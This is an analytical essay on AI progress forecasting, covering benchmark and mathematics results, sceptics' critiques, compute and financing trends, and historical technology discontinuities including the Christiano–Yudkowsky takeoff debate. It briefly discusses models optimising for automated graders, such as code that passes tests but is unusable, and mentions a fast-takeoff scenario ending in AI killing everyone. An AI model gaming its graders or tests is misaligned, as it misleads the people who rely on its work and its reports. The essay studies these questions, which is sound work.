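The ARC Prize Foundation designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to test learning from little experience. A player gets a small, unfamiliar game with no instructions and has to work out its rules and goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 79%, according to the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

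Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same, so what looks like a missing mental capacity may partly be a shortcoming of the software around it. The games are still much simpler than a job, each has a definite winning state, and developers had eight months to prepare for the format.

Open problems are a better test of new knowledge. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, meaning that for any positive d, the maximum number of pairs is below n^(1+d) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

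By July, mathematicians also had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Fable. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move each point of a space to another point. If the determinant of their derivatives is a nonzero constant, the formulas can be reversed near any point. The conjecture was that other polynomial formulas would then reverse them everywhere, and this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

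These results refute the claim that LLMs can only repeat what people already know. The proofs arguably recombine old ideas, but so does most human research. The results are much weaker evidence that LLMs can choose what to work on, because mathematicians had spent decades deciding that these questions mattered. They also come from a field where an expert or a computer can check a finished answer line by line.

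### What the sceptics think is missing

Carlini still expected something fundamental to limit exponential growth, but admitted, "I have no earthly idea what that limitation will be." Other sceptics propose more specific limits.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks LLMs lack a good world model, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. It can ignore irrelevant detail because it doesn't have to predict every word or pixel. A robot using Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to planning in general.

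The evidence on whether LLMs already have world models is mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet it developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later study, a model gave almost perfect driving directions for New York even though its internal map contained impossible streets. The directions got much worse when the researchers introduced detours, which exposed the flaw.

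LeCun would have a strong case if a system like his learned to plan long, unfamiliar tasks reliably while LLMs with more compute kept failing at them. World models have not done this yet. Oliver Cameron, who co-founded a company that builds them, compares today's general-purpose versions to GPT-2. LLMs have reached time horizons of about a working week on METR's software tasks, which counts against the strongest claims that they cannot plan.

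Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and thinks AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". In his view, models lack the ability to generalise. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and wins contests. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, with even more practice, which would explain why they score well on tests but do disappointing work. Researchers could test this by training a model heavily in one field and measuring how much it improves in a distant one. Sutskever is right if the gains stay close to the practice material however large the model becomes.

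David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, when he raised over $1 billion for the company Ineffable Intelligence. He thinks a system that starts by imitating people can't learn from its own experience alone. His best evidence is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading chess program without studying a human game. But AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and unambiguous results, and most jobs provide neither. In a 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton suggested taking rewards from measurements of the world, such as a student's exam results or a user's heart rate. A system that became superhuman at teaching or laboratory science this way would support Silver's view. AI models' mathematical results in 2026 don't settle the question, because the models started from human text and then improved through the kind of trial and error he favours.

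The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks handle facts and abstractions unreliably because they have no explicit symbols and rules. He favours hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine a network with software that manipulates symbols. Yuan Cao, who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, also wants a hybrid, and compares an LLM to a net that has small holes however densely it is woven. Cao's company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, they got a similar result, which shows how hard it is to prove that an LLM could not have produced an idea.

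At the end of 2024, Marcus made his doubts testable by betting the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can verify, which looks close to achievable now that AI systems routinely write proofs in Lean. Another is to write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, which is much harder to judge. In 2025, Marcus argued that leading LLMs' use of code and other symbolic tools vindicated hybrid systems. If LLMs with these tools do count as hybrids, current methods already include part of what he wanted, and his dispute with believers in scaling is partly about who deserves the credit.

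Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might reach artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities, "with some innovation". He gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. He has also named continual learning, long-term planning and genuine invention as weaknesses. To test for invention, he has proposed giving an AI only the physics that was available to Einstein and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. This requires more than proving a famous conjecture, because Einstein had to decide which puzzle was worth pursuing as well as solve it.

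### Work that needs judgement

If the sceptics are right, models should do worst on tasks that a program can't score. METR's original tasks couldn't show this because they were scored automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that automatic scoring tended to make the tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

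METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is compatible with the first result if a competent design can still be one that nobody at METR would use. The improvement is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but a growth rate can't be calculated from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

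Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured a similar weakness more precisely. They used Claude to write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were clear. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% figure is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have been little better than chance.

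Weak judgement limits what a model can gain from making many attempts. In a knockout contest among eight proposals, a judge who picks the better of any pair 77% of the time will choose the best proposal overall 46% of the time. A judge who is right about 60% of pairs will choose it 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random choice. So although a model can generate a thousand research ideas overnight, this helps much less than a thousand attempts at a proof. However, the TASTE score measures agreement with researchers, who can all follow the same mistaken fashion.

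Automatic scoring can also hide poor work in programming. METR gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but needed changes before anyone could use it, because it had too few tests or was badly written. The sample was small, and the gap between working and usable code may have changed since, because the models are now old.

The difficulty of checking work automatically doesn't explain every failure by AI agents. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). A program can test much of that code for speed and accuracy, so size and complexity probably matter too. OpenAI's division of labour fits both explanations. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated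 "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

### The data people need

People also seem to learn from far less data than AI systems do. Transformer's writer had to log 50 supervised hours before taking a driving test in Florida, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation. The ratio is similar for language. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter at most about 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Byrnes sees the efficiency of human learning as a reason to expect a better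 algorithm modelled on the brain.

Both comparisons exaggerate the difference. The learner driver had already spent well over a decade seeing and moving, with a brain that evolution had prepared for both. Waymo's cars covered most of their miles when they could already drive. An LLM also learns far more than a child does, including law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at DeepMind, suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general.

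A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text used to train a large LLM. LeCun uses this to argue for learning from video, but it also means that children learn from a lot of data. Visual data can't fully explain how children learn so well, though, since people who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence with far less sensory input.

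An adult learning a new skill is more like a trained model facing a new problem than an untrained network. On ARC-AGI-3, which involves roughly this comparison, the gap between people and models has shrunk quickly. The amount of training needed also matters less for software, because a company can train a model once and then run a million copies. The supply of additional data is a separate constraint.

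The gap matters most for knowledge that exists in only one place. A new employee spends months learning why a company's systems are built as they are and which colleagues to trust. An LLM can read notes about all this, but its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a year on the job doesn't change it the way it would a person. Branwen expected continual learning to emerge if developers kept training large models while they were in use. In his later notes on *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he says that research still strongly supports this but that nobody trains models this way in practice. Continual learning may therefore need only engineering and money, or it may be one of the ideas Hassabis says are missing.

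### From checkable tasks to most tasks

Developers can extend current methods by making more work checkable, using simulated offices, detailed marking schemes and models that grade other models. But training then improves whatever the grader measures, which may not match the quality of the work. In a mild case, a model writes code that passes its tests but that no maintainer would accept. A bad business strategy that impresses an automated grader would be harder to notice, because the real result might take years to arrive.

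Small weaknesses in judgement also add up over a long project. Suppose a project requires ten independent decisions and fails if any is wrong. An expert who gets each one right 95% of the time will succeed in 60% of projects. A model that is right 90% of the time will succeed in 35%, even if it does everything between the decisions faster and better. Real projects fail less often than this because people notice and correct mistakes, but the same effect can make a model worse than experts at most long tasks even when it is better at most short ones.

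Results from 2026 make it likely that current methods will surpass experts at most computer work that can be checked easily and reliably, provided that compute keeps growing. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about cognitive work in general, where Hassabis's even odds seem about right, and weaker still about physical work. The most useful new evidence would be repeated measurements on the same judgement tasks. If METR's staff begin to use evaluations designed by models, the case for scaling will be much stronger. If models keep settling famous conjectures for another two years and the staff still find model-designed evaluations useless, Sutskever's explanation will be hard to reject.

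## How long can compute, data and spending keep growing?

The compute used to train leading AI models has been growing far faster than the world economy, which can't continue indefinitely. Several forecasters expect a slowdown around 2030. A capability trend that depends on compute would then slow too, unless another source of progress compensated.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

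| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× |

Training compute grows fivefold each year because developers spend 3.5 times as much as the year before and each dollar buys about one and a half times as much computing. Electricity demand is also rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

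The fivefold figure is uncertain for recent models because companies have published little about their training since early 2025. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis posted online, counts chips instead. It compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and finds that the newer system would have 160 times as much computing power, which is growth of about 3.55 times a year. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt also expected about 3.5 times a year. Four times a year is a reasonable round number.

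### Money

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle build much of the world's AI infrastructure. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year, and the cash from their operations about 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending.

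Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic to lease. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest. The rest of the deal has no guarantee and ranks behind it for repayment, so it pays 8.5%.

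Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Broadcom guarantees debt that finances chips it profits from, so a collapse in AI demand could hurt the borrower and the guarantor at the same time.

The size of the economy is a harder limit. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow their compute faster than the total supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) illustrates how long this might last. If the two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years.

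After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling it every year, the industry would have to raise spending about 2.7-fold a year, with better chips supplying the rest. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current annual world output.

Investment analysts expect spending to level off long before that. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the large cloud companies spending $777 billion in 2026, then between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. But such forecasts have recently been much too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

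### Chips, power, time and data

Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a very large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four or five. Epoch expected these delays to push the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

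That looks too pessimistic so far. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, but its president has since testified that it would triple to $50 billion in 2026. Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Hyperion is now due to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028.

Chip factories could become a bottleneck around 2029. Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that AI chips used about 15% of manufacturing capacity, which left fewer than three doublings before growth would require new factories. Memory and packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts, were tighter constraints in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

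On current trends, the largest training run will need about 10 gigawatts of power by 2030, as much as only the largest power plants generate. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats this as a serious organisational problem but not a barrier before 2030, because developers can spread a run across several sites.

Training runs have also been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that they will last a year by about 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Much longer runs make little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better methods and chips can overtake them. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

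AI developers will probably run out of public, human-written text to train on before 2030. Epoch AI estimates the stock at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, and training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If datasets kept growing at that rate from there, they would reach the lower estimate in 2026 and the upper one in 2028. Images, video and audio might enlarge the stock tenfold.

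Models can also generate their own training data. DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material to produce trillions of tokens for training R1. Generating data works best where a program can check the answers, so a shortage of text pushes developers towards reinforcement learning.

### What a slowdown would do to the odds

If compute grows fourfold a year, it will be 256 times larger after four years. If budgets stop growing and only chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, compute will grow 4.9-fold in four years and take about 14 years to grow 256-fold.

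This difference is the basis for thinking that the years before about 2030 matter most. Suppose each doubling of compute has a 5% chance of producing a decisive advance. Fourfold annual growth means two doublings a year, and a chance of about 10% a year. Chip improvement alone means 0.58 doublings a year, and a chance of about 3%. The four years of fast growth have a combined chance of 34%. If they produce no decisive advance, it would take another 14 years at the slower rate to get the same chance.

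According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, some people inside AI companies have called their timelines bimodal, meaning they expected powerful AI either during the rapid build-up or many years after it. The post calls this view slightly overstated but accepts the basic reasoning.

The slowdown would probably be less abrupt than in this example, because chips bought in earlier years keep working. If annual purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold and spending then froze, the installed total would still grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Greenblatt also expects slower compute growth to take perhaps two or three years to slow AI progress, so a slowdown in 2029 might not show up in AI's abilities until 2031 or 2032.

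*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the exponential growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.49-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time for time horizons would lengthen to about two years. Distant milestones would be delayed more than near ones, because more of the progress towards them would happen at the slower rate.

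The weakest premise is that every doubling has the same chance of success. If finding a new paradigm depends mainly on how many people are looking for it, the odds of success after 2030 fall much less. Budgets also depend on results, so AI that earned trillions of dollars could fund more growth. Less growth might be needed if AI sped up its own research.

### What reinforcement learning buys

Compute could also become less effective while still growing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that this was happening as developers shifted from pre-training, the initial phase of predicting text, to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

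His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. They show the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the model used 100 times as much compute for reasoning, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because that gain is roughly half as large, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in reasoning. Results from o3, the next model, fitted the same pattern.

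Ord then compared this with pre-training, which had grown about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Other researchers had estimated that matching the progress from one such generation takes about 1,000 times as much reasoning. Each tenfold increase in reasoning corresponds to a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, so by this calculation one more generation's worth of progress would need a million times as much reinforcement learning.

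The poor returns from scaling reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it used little compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds only about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were close. Having models reason for longer instead is expensive, because a company pays for the extra reasoning every time someone uses the model.

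The millionfold figure is very rough. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on their compute axes, and the conversion to pre-training relies on separate estimates from other systems. The calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same.

*METR Time Horizons* used a similar idea to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had helped double the pace of progress since 2024 while using a small fraction of training compute. Once that fraction became sizeable, the pace would probably return to its pre-2024 level.

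The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability, and the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning training, the rate is 6 points a year. The latest doubling time for time horizons is about the same as the one in the forum post. A slowdown could still come in 2027, but the prediction was wrong about its first year.

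Ord's argument about cost is harder to test, because a rising score doesn't show how much compute produced it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so greater spending may be raising scores despite poor returns. Hardware has also become better suited to long reasoning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts one year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Companies don't publish enough about their training to separate the effects of spending and hardware from those of better methods.

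### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argues more generally that the relationship between compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* summarises the evidence. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B has 4.5% of BLOOM 176B's parameters and also outperforms it. Hooker found a similar trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

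Parameter count is a poor measure of training compute. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon-180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B needed about a fifth of Falcon's compute, which is still an impressive saving for models released less than a year apart.

These comparisons set new small models against old large ones. They show that methods have improved, which lowers the constant A in the scaling law and helps models of every size. To show that size has stopped mattering, Hooker would need examples of new large models that fail to beat small ones built the same way. Meta's Llama 3 suggests that size still matters, since the 70-billion-parameter version outperforms the 8-billion-parameter one.

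Hooker's examples are a better argument against using compute alone to forecast progress. Greenblatt judged in 2025 that better algorithms explained most of the previous two years' gains. He thought a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3. If he is right, AI could keep improving quite quickly after budgets level off. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Epoch AI cites some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Epoch considers the strength of that dependence a key uncertainty.

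## How often do technologies jump far above their past trend?

A forecast based on past trends will fail if a single advance jumps far above the trend, even if money, chips and data keep growing. The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how rare such jumps are. The main source is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group expanded until 2020. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

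### Counting a jump in years

To measure a discontinuity, AI Impacts fits a straight line or an exponential curve to the record up to a given date, then calculates how many more years the next advance would have taken at that rate. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. An invention now raises it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

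A jump counts as moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equals more. The researchers also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that the new point clearly broke with the earlier trend. They found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its past trend. Ten of these were large and robust, and five were moderate and robust. In the other 48, the earlier trend was too short, noisy or irregular to be sure that the new point broke with it.

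| Large, robust jump | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
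| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found at least one jump of this kind in 12 of the 38 trends. Such jumps were more common than expected, though still uncommon. On average, a trend had about one per thousand years, but together the jumps made up 14% of all progress.

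Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest won many researchers over to deep learning, did not produce one, although the trend before it was only two years long.

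### Two jumps worked through

Before 1858, news from New York travelled to London by ship, which took more than a week. The first transatlantic cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, the 140-character message that AI Impacts used as its standard would take about four hours. Ships had never improved nearly that fast, so this is a clear break from the past trend. The cable failed after about a month, and it took another eight years to get a second one working.

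Even in this case, whether there was a jump depends on the measure. Grace points out that a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Measured by how much information a line can carry multiplied by the distance it carries it, telecommunications progressed smoothly from 1840 to 2015.

The size of the jump to nuclear weapons depends much more on how the past trend is drawn, though it is a jump on either an exponential curve or a straight line. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit weight of it. This rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. On an exponential trend, the earlier rise is one doubling every 500 years, so the 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000. On a linear trend of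 1.5 units per thousand years, the same increase would take three million years.

The first nuclear weapons may not have delivered more explosive power per dollar than conventional bombs. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they did, though its data on this are weak. The Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The jump equivalent to thousands of years of progress was in the explosive power that one aeroplane could deliver.

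The *Great Eastern* is the least secure of the ten jumps, because how far it was ahead of the past trend depends on which curve is used. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a hyperbola that reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It also never filled its holds and lost money for years.

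Jumps were more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Progress seems to be smoother on measures closer to what people want.

Some jumps also had causes that were visible beforehand. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, a ballistic missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The trend for aircraft alone would not have shown that jump, but Grace thinks an observer who compared it with the trend for rockets could have predicted it.

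### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and offered bounties for suggestions. Its frequencies are therefore a loose upper limit for technology in general, as the group emphasises.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for being abrupt. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big. He guessed that a closer study would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which gave him four in 50, or 8%.

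Sempere's guess of a third matters, but his only support for it was rough. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two studies had seven clear candidates in common, three of which had proved large and robust. That would make the rate about five in 50. Sempere also relied mostly on encyclopedia articles, and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. But he thought AI Impacts' requirement for clear data excluded some real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing.

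To get an annual rate, Sempere measured the time each technology with a big jump took to reach it, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average was 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year. Combined with the 8%, this gives a randomly chosen technology less than a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in a given decade. For AI, he used his own judgement to raise the 8% to 30% and the 1% to 2%, which gives between 5% and 6% per decade. Most of that estimate comes from his adjustment, so it's better to treat it as one forecaster's opinion than as a historical frequency.

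### Crude versions and crowded fields

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* gives a reason specific to AI for expecting gradual progress. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would be very valuable, so companies would build it as soon as they could. The incredibly intelligent AI would then arrive in a world that earlier AIs had already transformed. Large improvements are easiest to find where few people have looked, and when many rich companies compete, someone has usually found them already.

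Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021, at the start of his long online debate with Christiano. One of his main examples was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A week later, in a discussion with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano tried to measure that jump. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale. DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years.

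Christiano attributed this to Go having been a small field, in which individual programmers set the records until a large laboratory arrived. He expected the companies approaching powerful AI to have trillions of dollars of research behind them, so nobody could pull ahead in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that total spending on a field is a poor guide to spending on the approach that turns out to matter. Hardly any of the large sums spent on transport before 1903 went into machines like the Wright brothers'.

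### Chain reactions and apes

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but denied that its effects must be only slightly smaller. For example, whether a nuclear reaction grows or shrinks depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If the number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to less than a twenty-thousandth of its size over 10,000 generations. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. The two reactors are almost identical, and an engineer might turn one into the other in an hour.

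His other main example was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the components of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could unlock abilities it hadn't been improving. AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would pick up such a change early. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight.

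That seems a good reason not to infer a timetable for AI from human evolution. But it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point that human brains prove a fairly small biological change can produce very general abilities. Whether AI developers would reach weaker but useful versions of those abilities first depends on how the abilities work, which neither side could show.

Steady growth on a measure can also have abrupt effects. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but everything changes the year it goes from 66 to 200. Someone who later found the right measure would see the same steady growth in both years. Yudkowsky thought the effects would be even more sudden because regulations would keep useful but imperfect AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. Christiano expected early gains in manufacturing,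 computer chips and software, which have fewer such barriers.

### What bridges have to do with algorithms

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the use of historical cases altogether in a further discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He didn't see why the lengths of bridges should bear on whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that can do science as well as people on modest hardware.

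Cotra replied that bridges and AI are alike in one relevant way, in that people work hard to improve both. The historical record shows how often such people stumble on something far better than what they had. The researcher Carl Shulman added that AI speeding up its own development could produce very fast growth without any special discovery. Anyone who also expects a huge algorithmic leap at that moment is predicting two unusual events and should lower the probability. This is a strong argument against confidence in a sudden leap, unless the leap itself starts the self-improvement.

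A later exchange between Christiano and another commenter revealed a weakness in his rule about crowded fields, which rules out little if people can redefine the field after the event. Suppose a small group builds superintelligence using some unforeseen Technology X. A defender of the rule could then say that the field wasn't crowded because hardly anyone had worked on Technology X. Similarly, whether flight was a crowded field in 1903 depends on whether it includes balloons and airships or only aeroplanes, which few people were working on.

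Christiano answered that the same objection applies to rockets, solar panels and semiconductors. A Technology X could have upset any of those fields, but such upsets account for only a small share of past progress. New technologies also usually start out worse than the old ones. In an important field, investors notice the new technology before it catches up, so forecasters can follow both curves and estimate when they will cross.

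Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano thought AI might well look fairly different within 20 years, though probably not within five. The commenter agreed that Technology X was unlikely to appear in any particular year, but wouldn't have been very surprised to see it within ten. If Christiano is right about crossing curves, the world would get a few years' warning, which counts heavily against foom but doesn't help someone who has to make a ten-year forecast now.

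The commenter also suggested that new ideas mostly change how fast a technology improves and only sometimes cause an immediate jump. AI Impacts' data fit this quite well. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace made this comparison quickly and thinks it needs checking. If it holds, a timeline is more likely to go wrong because the rate of progress changes than because of a single jump.

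### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on questions about AI, science or technology, and complained that Yudkowsky claimed past surprises as victories without making predictions that could fail. Yudkowsky had difficulty finding bets because he, too, would forecast the next few years by extending any reliable trend. The two disagreed mainly about what would happen near the end, when Yudkowsky expected AI to kill everyone, which would leave him unable to collect his winnings.

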